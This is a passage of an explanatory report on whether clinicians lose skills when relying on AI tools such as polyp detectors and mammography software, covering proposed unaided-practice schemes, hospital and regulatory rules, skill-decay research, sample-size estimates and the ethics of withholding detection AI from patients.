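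People seem to add the most when they judge what the AI has flagged. In the British GEMINI study, which *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes, senior readers reviewed 1,345 mammograms that the AI had flagged after human readers had decided not to recall the woman. They called back 55 women and found 11 cancers. Without that review, the choice would have been to recall all 1,345 or to miss the 11. (Some of the women they didn't recall may also have had cancer.)

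Radiologists may not need to keep the skill of clearing ordinary mammograms. In the AITIC trial (abstract reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer, 2026), no human read the mammograms that the AI classed as low-risk. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, although recalls rose by 14.8 per cent. The increase in detection may be unusual. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found that reading with AI detected about as many cancers as reading by two humans.

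The two skills may not be separable, however. A radiologist learns what a suspicious shadow looks like partly by seeing thousands of harmless ones. If she sees only the mammograms that the AI flags, her judgement of those might get worse too. If so, she would need to read some ordinary mammograms for practice, even though the AI clears them well enough without her.

AI is also better at some parts of diagnosing written cases than at others. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 language models on 29 cases. The models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) and stronger at naming the final diagnosis. That makes differential diagnosis a better candidate for unaided practice, at least until newer models improve at it. The benefit of unaided practice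 is much less clear where an AI is more capable than its reviewer at every part of the task.

### Finding polyps and calculating doses

These considerations give different answers for two common clinical skills. The dose software here is ordinary software, but the same questions apply to it.

| | Finding polyps | Calculating a drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the tool missing? | Always, at a hospital that never bought a detector | Rarely, since any phone has a calculator |
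| Are its errors visible without the skill? | False marks often are, missed growths are not | Large errors are, to someone who knows the usual dose |
| How long would relearning take? | Unknown | Probably hours |
| How much harm can an error do? | A cancer years later, though most small adenomas never become one | Serious injury within hours |
| Does the tool do better alone? | It can't work alone, because someone has to steer the camera | Yes, at the arithmetic |

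Polyp-finding is worth keeping mainly because misses go unnoticed and the detector can mark only what the doctor brings into view. Exposing the whole bowel wall is therefore the most important part of the skill to keep. Recognising a growth on the screen is easier to hand over to the detector, but doctors still need that ability for growths it misses. These reasons don't show that AI-off sessions would preserve either part of the skill, and the conflicting results from Poland and Norway don't settle the question.

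Mistakes in drug doses can do more harm, but much less of the unaided skill is worth keeping. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and needs 15 mg per kilogram of a medicine that contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. The dose is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml. If someone types the weight as 120 kg, the software will give 75 ml, and a nurse who has given the medicine before should see at once that this is far too much. If someone enters the weight in pounds (about 26), the answer will be about 16 ml, which is roughly double the right dose and much easier to miss. To catch these errors, the nurse needs a rough idea of the right dose for a child of that size. Long multiplication wouldn't help her, because the software's arithmetic is correct. She can practise estimating the dose by guessing the volume before she looks at the screen, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require anyone to switch the software off.

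## What schemes for unaided work have been proposed or adopted?

Doctors, educators and journalists have suggested many ways of arranging unaided work, but as of November 2026 no hospital seems to have announced a rule that staff must regularly work without AI, and no regulator seems to require one. A clinician can guess a drug dose before looking at the screen without asking permission, but most other kinds of unaided work need a manager to decide when the AI goes off and to accept the lost time.

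### The proposal from eye doctors and airline safety staff

The most detailed proposal, published on 31 January 2026, comes from Ong and colleagues, who include researchers at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London as well as flight-safety staff at Lufthansa. They suggest that hospitals using AI could consider "manual proficiency quotas", under which each clinician would handle some cases without it. They don't specify how many cases, who would choose them, or what would happen to a clinician who did badly.

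Ong and colleagues wrote only that medicine should consider minimum unaided practice. *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (Ophthalmology Times, 2026) put this more firmly, as a recommendation that institutions "set minimum unaided practice requirements", and described the simulator training as mandatory. In comments published by HTN (2026), a British health-technology news site, Ong emphasised simulators and didn't mention quotas.

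Ong and colleagues also recommend unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI. The paper they cite for this, *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), instead proposes leaving the AI on and secretly making it give bad advice to see whether the user notices. Someone could pass that test and still be unable to do the job without AI.

### How the schemes would work

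The table shows how a hospital or firm might run each scheme. The proposals leave many details open, so some entries are only the most natural assumption.

| Scheme | Who decides when the AI is off | What the worker sees | Does a real patient or client go without AI? | Extra time | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-off session | A manager, in advance | Ordinary cases, no AI | Yes | Whatever the AI normally saves | Working without AI |
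| Quota | A manager sets the number, the worker may pick the cases | Ordinary cases, no AI | Yes | Whatever the AI normally saves | Working without AI |
| Random withholding | Software, case by case | A notice that the AI is off for this case | Yes | Whatever the AI normally saves | Measuring unaided skill |
| Surprise break | A manager, in secret | The AI disappears without warning | Yes | Whatever the AI normally saves, plus a debrief | Measuring readiness |
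| Unaided first read | The worker, or a software setting | The case first, the AI's output afterwards | No | From seconds to the length of the whole task | Catching AI errors, measuring skill |
| Archived cases | A trainer | A past case, then the right answer | No | All of it is extra | Measuring skill, practising judgement |
| Simulator session | A trainer | A staged case in which the AI fails or is missing | No | All of it is extra, including the trainer's | Working without AI, catching AI errors |

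AI-off sessions are the simplest scheme to organise. If the date determines whether the software is on, as it did in Poland, nobody has to remember to switch it off and doctors cannot save the easy patients for non-AI days. Installing the software in only some rooms, as in Yokohama, has much the same effect if doctors rotate between rooms.

How much longer unaided work takes depends on how much time the AI saves. Suppose that AI drafts cut a radiologist's average report from eight minutes to six. A session of 24 reports without the drafts would then take her 48 minutes longer. A polyp detector, by contrast, saves the doctor no time during the examination. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that it adds about nine seconds to withdrawal time. Doing a colonoscopy without it therefore takes the doctor no extra time, but a patient may leave with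 a growth that only the detector would have caught.

Under a quota, the radiologist could spread the same 24 reports over a month and do them when the department was quiet, but she might choose the easiest scans. Ong and colleagues want unaided cases to serve as a benchmark as well as practice, and cases the clinician picks wouldn't be a fair benchmark.

Random withholding solves this problem by having software choose, say, one scan in ten to be read without AI. Nobody seems to have proposed it specifically to maintain skill, though it is an obvious way to measure skill. The screen would have to show that the AI is off. Otherwise a doctor who sees no marks on a scan may assume that the AI has checked it and found nothing, which is worse than having no AI. Warm's *Deskilling and Automation Bias* cites a 2023 laboratory study by Wang and colleagues of "AI suppression" as a strategy against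 automation bias. Clinicians in that study read knee scans, and 45.5 per cent of the mistakes they made with AI came from following its wrong recommendations. Withholding the AI's advice to prevent such mistakes could help the patient, but it isn't designed to keep the doctor in practice.

Surprise breaks need more safeguards than planned sessions. Hunter and colleagues worked out several for their drills that would also suit surprise breaks. A manager could secretly choose a time that avoids emergencies, or some doctors could be allowed to cancel a drill they consider too risky. Afterwards, someone would check whether the drill had harmed anyone and discuss it with the staff. In a few settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. An emergency department might reasonably limit surprise breaks from AI to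 training environments too.

The unaided first read has the most varied supporters, probably because the patient or client still gets the benefit of the AI. Warm, a physician writing for medical educators, suggests that students write a progress note themselves and then compare it with a language model's version. A columnist for the Brazilian newspaper GaúchaZH recommends that once a week people choose an important task they normally give to the AI, do it alone first, then compare the two results and check whether the gap is growing. A growing gap could also mean that the AI has improved. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* ("Is AI 'deskilling' doctors?") describes software that delays its suggestions instead of showing them by default.

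How much time a first read adds depends on what the person has to record. A radiologist who notes "probably benign" before opening the AI's output spends a few extra seconds. A student who writes the whole note loses all the time the AI would have saved and spends more time comparing the note with the AI's, but gets more practice.

Feedback is easiest to give on archived cases, because the trainer already knows the answer. The trainer can also include conditions that a clinician might otherwise see once in five years. The Finnish accountants used their old client files in a similar way.

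In a simulator, a trainer can also make the AI fail in ways that would be unsafe with a real patient. Warm imagines nurses training in anaesthesia with software that automatically keeps a patient's circulation stable. The software is occasionally "blinded", and the trainees have to notice and take over. The debrief then covers the signs that should have prompted them to take over.

Simulators are the most expensive option. Ong and colleagues note that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, an average of 16 hours a year. At that rate, a department of 20 doctors would lose 320 hours of clinical work a year, not counting the trainers' time. Ong and colleagues don't propose a figure for doctors, but they mention a precedent in eye surgery, where some surgeons rehearse what to do if the gel inside the eye leaks out during a cataract operation. Those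 drills are mostly ad hoc, which suggests that voluntary AI-failure drills would take place in some departments but not others.

### Has anyone tested a scheme?

No trial seems to have assigned professionals to either periodic unaided work or constant AI use and then compared how well they kept their skills. VietNamNet also reports that no clinical trial has shown that any strategy prevents deskilling. The strategies it lists include an unaided first read and delayed AI suggestions.

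The nearest thing to periodic withholding is the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, in which each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before getting the AI detector, 100 with it and 100 after losing it. The researchers had expected any improvement to last after they removed the detector. The study shows that ordinary clinics can arrange a long unaided period and track the results, but a single withdrawal can't show whether alternating between aided and unaided work would have protected anyone.

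### What hospitals have adopted

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are putting safeguards in place to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. But most of the safeguards that hospitals have described publicly concern which tools they buy and how staff use them.

The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York has come closest to a rule about unaided work. Its chief medical and information officer, Sam Amirfar, requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they use an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. He compares this to children learning multiplication before they get a calculator. The rule applies to experienced clinicians as well as new staff. DistilINFO describes no test of whether people meet the condition and no later check that they still do. As described,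 the rule would allow a doctor who could once read scans alone to use AI for every scan afterwards.

Other hospitals concentrate on the tools. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health's head of academic programmes warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills, and that the organisation scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. In *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review), Amer Saati of Adventist Health says each tool must prove clinically sound, reliable and transparent before staff use it. Mount Sinai's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) calls for staff to learn what each tool does and how to use its output properly and explain it to patients. These measures may prevent harm from bad software, and Mount Sinai's training may help staff question the output, but none of them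 gives staff practice at doing the task without AI.

Some hospital leaders are still deciding which skills to protect. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, raised the question at a conference covered by Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, and said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System was less concerned. As a surgeon, he had once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but he said that 15 or 20 years later they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. His example is a fair warning against preserving every old skill, but it worked out because surgeons became able to treat complications with the new technology, and a hospital can't count on a similar advance before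 its doctors get out of practice.

### What professional bodies and regulators require

Brazil has some of the most explicit rules on doctors' use of AI. A resolution published by the Federal Council of Medicine (CFM, 2026) on 27 February 2026 made human supervision compulsory and left every final decision with the doctor. Doctors may reject the AI's advice without penalty if they follow technical and ethical standards. They may also switch off a system they judge unsuitable in a given situation, but must take responsibility for doing so. The rules took effect in late August, 180 days after publication.

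The resolution requires doctors to keep up to date with the limits and biases of the systems they use, but not to work without them or show that they can. The GaúchaZH columnist criticizes this, pointing out that the rules protect a doctor's right to disagree with the machine without giving her the competence to do so. The right to switch a system off doesn't clearly help either, since it covers tools a doctor thinks unsuitable, not good tools she wants a break from.

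Two other provisions could matter more in practice. Patients may refuse AI in their care, so Brazilian doctors will sometimes have to work without it, whether or not they have practised. Doctors must also note in the patient's record when AI has supported a decision. A hospital could use those notes to count the cases each doctor handled without AI, which it would need to do to run a quota.

International rules also focus on supervision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes World Health Organization guidance that calls for qualified professionals to be involved when hospitals use large AI models, and the EU's AI Act, which calls for high-risk systems to have oversight measures that let people monitor them and step in. Hunter and colleagues add that the Act directs developers to take account of people's tendency to over-rely on such systems. These rules could be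 read as implying some unaided practice, on the grounds that nobody can supervise a task they can no longer do, but a hospital could equally answer that it meets them by hiring qualified staff and training them on the software.

Pedersen and colleagues mention a curriculum from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy that aims to make endoscopists' use of AI safe and effective. But no endoscopy or radiology society seems to have set a minimum amount of continuing unaided work. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* finds no consensus on how endoscopists and AI should work together, which makes it hard for a society to specify how often endoscopists should work without AI.

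### Practical obstacles

Productivity targets are the most obvious problem. If an employer sets a target of 40 reports a day on the assumption that everyone has AI, a radiologist who does some of them unaided will fall behind or hurry. Hurrying is bad for her patients and probably poor practice for her too. The employer would need to lower the target for unaided work, and so pay for the lost output. Brazil's rules forbid institutions to impose targets that override doctors' clinical conduct, but this may not cover a target for the number of reports. The rules could also make a compulsory quota of unaided work harder to introduce, because they give doctors a right to use AI as a support tool.

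A worker also can't always turn off only the part of the AI that replaces her own judgment. A polyp detector is easy to switch off because the doctor still has the ordinary video. But the GaúchaZH columnist points out that software which began by transcribing consultations now comes in versions that suggest treatment and draft prescriptions. A doctor who wanted to practise choosing treatments might have to give up the transcription too and go back to typing, unless the supplier provides separate switches. If software has already sorted the day's scans by urgency, a radiologist who turns off its marks can still tell from the order which scans it rated most urgent.

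Staff may also use other AI tools without telling anyone. Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health, recommends committees that can prevent this "shadow AI" by providing safe, approved tools, according to the American Medical Association. An AI-off session works against that remedy because it removes the approved tool but leaves staff with the chatbots on their phones. Hunter and colleagues expect some people to evade drills this way, and suggest using the debrief to explain the drill's purpose and the risks of outside tools. If a doctor consults a chatbot during an AI-off session, she gets advice from a tool the hospital never checked, and the hospital records the case as unaided.

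## How much unaided work is enough, and how can it be measured?

Nobody knows how much unaided work a professional needs to stay good at a task, because no study seems to have compared different amounts. Ong and colleagues proposed quotas for doctors without suggesting a number. A hospital choosing one can look to research on forgetting and to existing rules on minimum caseloads, but neither was designed for people who use AI for part of their work. The hospital would also struggle to tell whether its quota was working, because an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) varies too much by chance to reveal a moderate decline in one doctor.

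### How fast people forget

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles about people who learned a skill and then stopped using it. Researchers typically trained people, tested them, waited, and tested them again. The review reports the loss in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person scores below about 84 per cent of the original scores.

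| Time without practice | Data points | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.0 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.5 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.9 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.7 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.4 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.0 |
| Over a year | 3 | 1.3 |

The losses don't grow steadily as the gap lengthens, probably because researchers tested different tasks at different gaps. Over half the data points come from gaps of a week or less, which are of little use for setting a yearly quota. Arthur and colleagues write that after more than a year the average person performed at "less than 92% of their performance level" before the gap. That figure is almost certainly a percentile, rather than a sign that performance fell by about 8 per cent. They put the loss at 1.4 standard deviations (slightly more than their table gives), which would leave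 the average person below about 92 per cent of the original scores.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer review with more data on long gaps, pools 457 reports on skills that involve movement. After about 6.5 months without practice, people had lost half the accuracy they gained in training, and after about 13 months they had lost half the speed. The loss of accuracy grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or nearly one standard deviation a year. On these figures, a short unaided session every month looks safer than a long one every year.

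That is only a starting guess, because the people in these studies had usually learned the skill recently and then stopped using it, whereas an endoscopist with a detector keeps practising much of it and should forget more slowly. Neither review covers the skill that radiologists rely on most. Arthur and colleagues left out perceptual skills, such as telling things apart by how they look, and the newer review includes only skills with a physical component.

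Skills seem to fade faster on some kinds of task than on others. In Arthur and colleagues' data, people lost more on cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75), and far more when researchers measured accuracy (1.00) than speed (0.32). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also links heavier mental demands to more forgetting. However, the dissertation behind the newer review, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), found that people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones, possibly because complex tasks take more effort to learn.

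People may also forget less if they overlearn a task, which means they keep practising after they can already do it. Arthur and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less. Their analysis found little effect, but only 30 of their data points included information on overlearning, and the amount of overlearning varied little. If the effect is real, a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies should need less unaided practice than one who has just qualified.

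The timing of practice probably matters too. Experiments on learning generally find that people remember more when they spread the same amount of practice over several sessions. Arthur and colleagues didn't analyse spacing, but Tatel has related evidence. People who had occasional chances to perform a task during the gap, for example in an earlier test or on a simulator, kept more of their accuracy than people who had none, but not more of their speed. This is some of the best support for periodic unaided work, although it comes from people who otherwise weren't doing the task at all.

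### What minimum caseloads can tell us

Breast screening has some of the clearest rules on the minimum number of cases a professional must read. *Breast screening*, the British government's guidance on reading mammograms, requires at least 5,000 cases a year. US regulations, as published in the eCFR, require doctors to have read 960 mammograms in the previous 24 months, or about 480 a year. British Columbia requires 2,500 a year, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*.

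Britain and the United States differ tenfold in how many mammograms they require readers to interpret, which suggests that nobody has found how much practice a reader needs. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (Cornford, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) says that the British figure originally came from expert opinion. No continuing competency test for mammogram readers existed when the US government proposed its requirements in 1996 (Federal Register, 1996), so the government relied on training and experience.

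Cornford and colleagues then checked whether people who read more cases read them better, using records of 759 British readers and 6.1 million women. They estimated that someone reading 2,000 cases a year called back 5.8 per cent of women for further tests, compared with 4.5 per cent for someone reading 10,000. Both found about the same number of cancers, between seven and eight per 1,000 women. Extra practice may therefore reduce false alarms without improving detection, or services may give more work to readers who are already good. The records also showed that 42 per cent of readers fell short of 5,000 cases a year, so a hospital can't assume that staff will meet a quota just because it exists.

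The British rules also contain something close to a quota of unaided cases. Two people read each mammogram, and in many centres the second can see what the first decided. An earlier version of the guidance required each person to do 1,500 first reads a year, which a colleague's verdict couldn't influence. The government has since changed that number, according to the update log for *Breast screening guidance for image reading* (2023). A hospital could count unaided reads in the same way.

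Endoscopy programmes also set yearly minimums for colonoscopies, and aviation regulators count a pilot's recent take-offs and landings. But nobody derived these rules for AI users. The mammogram minimums, for example, are numbers of cases, so a reader could presumably meet them while using AI on every case.

### Why ADR can't reveal one doctor's decline

A hospital would need many colonoscopies to notice a fall in one doctor's unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR). This makes it hard to avoid working out the right quota in advance by starting with a modest one and increasing it for any doctor whose unaided ADR falls.

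Suppose a doctor's unaided ADR drops from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, the fall that Budzyń and colleagues found across their Polish group. The hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop that size, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of declaring a change when there is none. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of unaided colonoscopies it needs in each period is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

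The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With $p_1 = 0.284$ and $p_2 = 0.224$, the formula gives about 820, and a slightly more exact version gives 825. The comparison needs 825 colonoscopies before the suspected decline and another 825 after it. A doctor who does 300 colonoscopies a year, a tenth of them unaided, would take more than 27 years to do 825 unaided.

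With 100 colonoscopies in each period, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the difference in adenoma detection rate (ADR) is about 12 points either way. A doctor whose true ADR had fallen by 6 points could easily appear to have improved, and the hospital would detect her decline only about one time in six. It would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a decline only if her ADR fell to about 13 per cent, less than half its starting level.

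The 19 Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 unaided colonoscopies each before the detector was introduced and 34 after. With so few, the interval for the change in one doctor's detection rate is about 20 percentage points either way. Pooling all 19 doctors' results made it possible to detect a fall in the group's rate, but not to tell which doctors need more practice. The formula also doesn't allow for changes in a doctor's mix of patients.

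AI-off sessions may still be worthwhile as practice, but they aren't a reliable check on each doctor if ADR is the only measure.

### Testing people on archived cases

A hospital can learn more about its clinicians' skill from each archived case than from each live one. British mammogram readers take a yearly test on archived cases, called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test* (Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Each reader judges the same 60 difficult cases at their usual workstation. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and another clear mammogram three years later confirmed the normal cases. Readers get feedback on every case as soon as they finish the set, and later learn how they compare with readers nationally.

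The 2021 set contained 28 breasts with cancer. In ordinary screening, with about eight cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would need to examine roughly 3,500 women's mammograms to see that many. She also wouldn't learn about some of the cancers she missed until years later.

The same advantage would apply to adenomas. An endoscopist who finds 90 per cent of the growths in a set of archived videos would find 71 per cent if she lost about a fifth of her detection ability, as the Polish figures might suggest. By the formula above, detecting that drop would take about 65 known growths in each test, instead of 825 colonoscopies in each period. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90 to 80 per cent, would take about 200 growths in each test.

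A short test can still be imprecise. If a reader finds 90 per cent of cancers, their score on a set with 28 cancers could be off by about 11 percentage points either way. The PERFORMS test-set scheme is better at identifying very poor performers. In *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) used it in an international screening trial and identified 2.7 per cent of readers as having extremely low cancer detection.

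People may also behave differently in a test, where calling a woman back has no consequences for her. Readers who do well on PERFORMS tend to do well in live screening, but the correlation is weak. Under the British *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, results from outside test schemes are compared with live data each year. That seems sensible for AI users too, provided the hospital keeps aided and unaided results separate.

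The Covid lockdown shows how hard test scores can be to interpret. British breast screening largely stopped for about three months in 2020, and the number of women screened fell by 44 per cent over the year. On that year's PERFORMS test, readers found 94.9 per cent of the cancers, the highest share in eight years, but correctly cleared only 78.9 per cent of the breasts that needed no recall. Michalopoulou and colleagues think that less live practice may have made readers temporarily too ready to recall. But readers had cleared a similar share, 78.8 per cent, in 2019, before the pandemic. The cases also change every year, so the 2020 set may have had obvious cancers and suspicious-looking normal breasts.

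Their scores give no sign that a few months of reduced practice made them miss more cancers. They also show why a test needs to count false alarms. Someone who marks every faint shadow will find nearly all the cancers, so a hospital that measured only detection would conclude that her skill was intact.

### A trial that could settle the amount

To find out how much unaided work people need, researchers would have to assign different amounts at random. An endoscopy trial could have five groups of doctors, who would work without the detector for 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of their patients. The date could determine when the detector was off, as it did in Poland.

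Comparing the group that always used the detector with the three that sometimes went without it would show whether unaided work helps at all, and comparing those three with one another would show how much is enough. The group that never used it would show how much everyone's performance changed for other reasons, such as experience or a different mix of patients. The Polish, Norwegian and Yokohama studies all lacked such a group.

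The trial would have to randomise doctors or whole centres, because randomising only patients would give every doctor a similar mixture of aided and unaided work. Randomising centres would be easier where doctors share rooms and equipment, and would stop doctors in different groups from influencing one another. But it would need many centres, because a few unusual ones could distort the result.

Doctors' adenoma detection rates also differ widely to begin with. The ASCO Post's *Colonoscopy adenoma detection rate inversely proportional to risk of interval colorectal cancer* reports rates for individual doctors from 7.4 to 52.5 per cent. The researchers should therefore measure everyone's unaided performance before the trial and spread strong and weak doctors evenly across the groups.

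These differences mean the trial has to be larger. Two colonoscopies by the same doctor are more alike than two by different doctors, so 100 by one doctor provide less information than one each by 100 doctors. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of colonoscopies per doctor and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between doctors. The spread of ADRs in The ASCO Post's article suggests that $\rho$ is about 0.03. With 100 colonoscopies per doctor, the multiplier is about 4, so each group needs about 3,300 colonoscopies instead of 825, done by 33 doctors. Five groups would take 165 doctors. Adjusting for each doctor's starting ADR would reduce that number, but the difference in ADR between working unaided 10 per cent of the time and 25 per cent is probably well under 6 points, and detecting a difference half as large takes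 roughly four times as many doctors.

A set of archived videos with plenty of known growths is therefore the more practical main test of unaided skill. Every doctor would take it without the detector at the start and again after a year or two, since research on forgetting suggests that a few months might be too short. At the end, every group would also do the same number of live colonoscopies unaided. The videos can't test how well doctors handle the camera, and without the live procedures there would be no unaided ADR to compare for the doctors who always used the detector.

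The researchers should avoid testing doctors every month. Tatel's results suggest that occasional tests can slow forgetting, so frequent ones could preserve the skills of doctors who were supposed to have no unaided practice. One solution is to test some doctors in each group only at the beginning and end.

Doctors' performance with the detector needs to be measured separately, both in live patients and on archived cases that include some of the detector's mistakes, because scheduled unaided work might improve only their performance without it. If doctors who worked unaided for 10 per cent of their patients did as well on every measure as those who did so for 50 per cent, a hospital could keep the detector on for 90 per cent of patients instead of 50. If doctors who always used the detector did just as well, the hospital would have little reason to switch it off to maintain their skills.

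## Is it ethical to withhold a helpful AI from patients?

If a hospital switches off a detector for real patients, whether in routine AI-off sessions or in a trial of them, some will probably go home with adenomas that the software would have marked. They take on that risk so that their doctor will do better with other patients. Whether a hospital may ask this of them depends partly on how much they stand to lose, and researchers know far more about how many extra adenomas doctors miss without the software than about how many extra cancers result.

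### How many more adenomas doctors find

*Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan and Repici, 2023) pooled 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.0 per cent of patients with CADe and 35.9 per cent without it. They also removed more harmless polyps with CADe, 0.52 per colonoscopy against 0.34. The benefit seems to vary by product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and found that the adenoma detection rate was 26 per cent higher in relative terms with ENDO-AID, the system the Polish centres used, and 15 per cent higher with GI Genius.

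Some trials found no benefit. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced endoscopists at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 38.4 per cent with computer-aided detection and 37.7 per cent without it. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* reports that the ADR also didn't differ in a trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test.

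The largest test in ordinary practice was in the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received GI Genius with 97 control facilities, using 334,200 colonoscopies.

| Adenoma detection rate | Before | After | Change in points |
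|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities given CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| Control facilities | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

The equipped facilities therefore gained 4.9 points relative to the controls. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22 per cent higher where CADe was available (odds ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). At detection rates near 50 per cent, that increase in odds means finding adenomas in about a tenth more patients.

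This result avoids one problem that Budzyń and colleagues raised about the randomised trials. In those trials, using the software may have made the same doctors worse at working without it, which would have exaggerated the software's benefit. The VA's control facilities had no detectors, so detectors could not have had this effect there.

The 4.9 points may also understate the software's effect when it is on, because Dominitz and colleagues knew which facilities had detectors but not which colonoscopies used them. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used the detector in more than 80 per cent of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But VA patients are mostly men, who have more adenomas than women, so a hospital with a larger share of women might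 gain less.

### How many cancers that prevents

No trial has yet shown that computer-assisted detection (CADe) during colonoscopy prevents cancer, and doctors still dispute whether it helps them find the more dangerous growths. The available estimates of its effect come mostly from models. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, March 2025) sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) and relies on a simulation of 100,000 people in their sixties over ten years.

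| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 |

If the model is right, a patient examined without the detector has about a 1 in 900 chance of getting a cancer it would have prevented. She is also less likely to need repeat colonoscopies. For every cancer the detector prevents, about 58 extra people go into follow-up, and many of them have growths that would never have harmed them. The estimate for cancers is very uncertain, ranging from 35 fewer cancers per 10,000 patients with the detector to 17 more.

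In the same simulation, CADe helped people less if they had a colonoscopy because of a positive stool test. HospiMedica's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Detects More Polyps but Has Modest Effect on Cancer Risk* reports that their ten-year risk of cancer fell only from 5.82 to 5.77 per cent. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* summarises a US model by Thiruvengadam and colleagues that estimated a larger benefit, with 79 fewer cancers and 34 fewer deaths per 10,000 people. That model followed people until death or age 100, with repeated colonoscopies from age 45, so a patient who had one examination without CADe would lose only part of the benefit.

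The ESGE assumes in its model that a higher ADR protects patients equally well whether it comes from the doctor's own skill or from software. There is good evidence linking doctors' own ADRs to later cancers. *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports that, in Dutch data on more than 420,000 colonoscopies, patients of endoscopists outside the top fifth for ADR had roughly two to three times the risk of a cancer appearing more than four years later. It is unknown whether raising ADR with software gives patients the same protection.

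Two studies of real patients offer encouraging but weak evidence. *Surveillance findings in high-risk patients after baseline computer-assisted detection colonoscopy* (Lui, Ko and colleagues, 2025) followed patients in Hong Kong who had another colonoscopy about 28 months after doctors removed high-risk growths. Doctors found an advanced adenoma in 6 of the 54 patients whose first examination had used CADe (11.1 per cent) and in 26 of 108 similar patients whose first examination hadn't (24.1 per cent). This is consistent with CADe having left fewer growths behind, but the groups were small and patients weren't randomly assigned to them.

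The other study is very large, but it compares two periods rather than patients examined with and without AI. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports that 0.21 per cent of US patients examined in 2015–2019 developed a cancer 6 to 36 months later, compared with 0.11 per cent of those examined in 2022–2025, when some hospitals had AI. The study's presenter, Muhammad Ali Butt, said that much else in the field changed over those years and that the result doesn't show causation. Adenomas are also recorded for only 3.6 per cent of patients in the later period, against about half in the VA, so the records must omit most adenomas.

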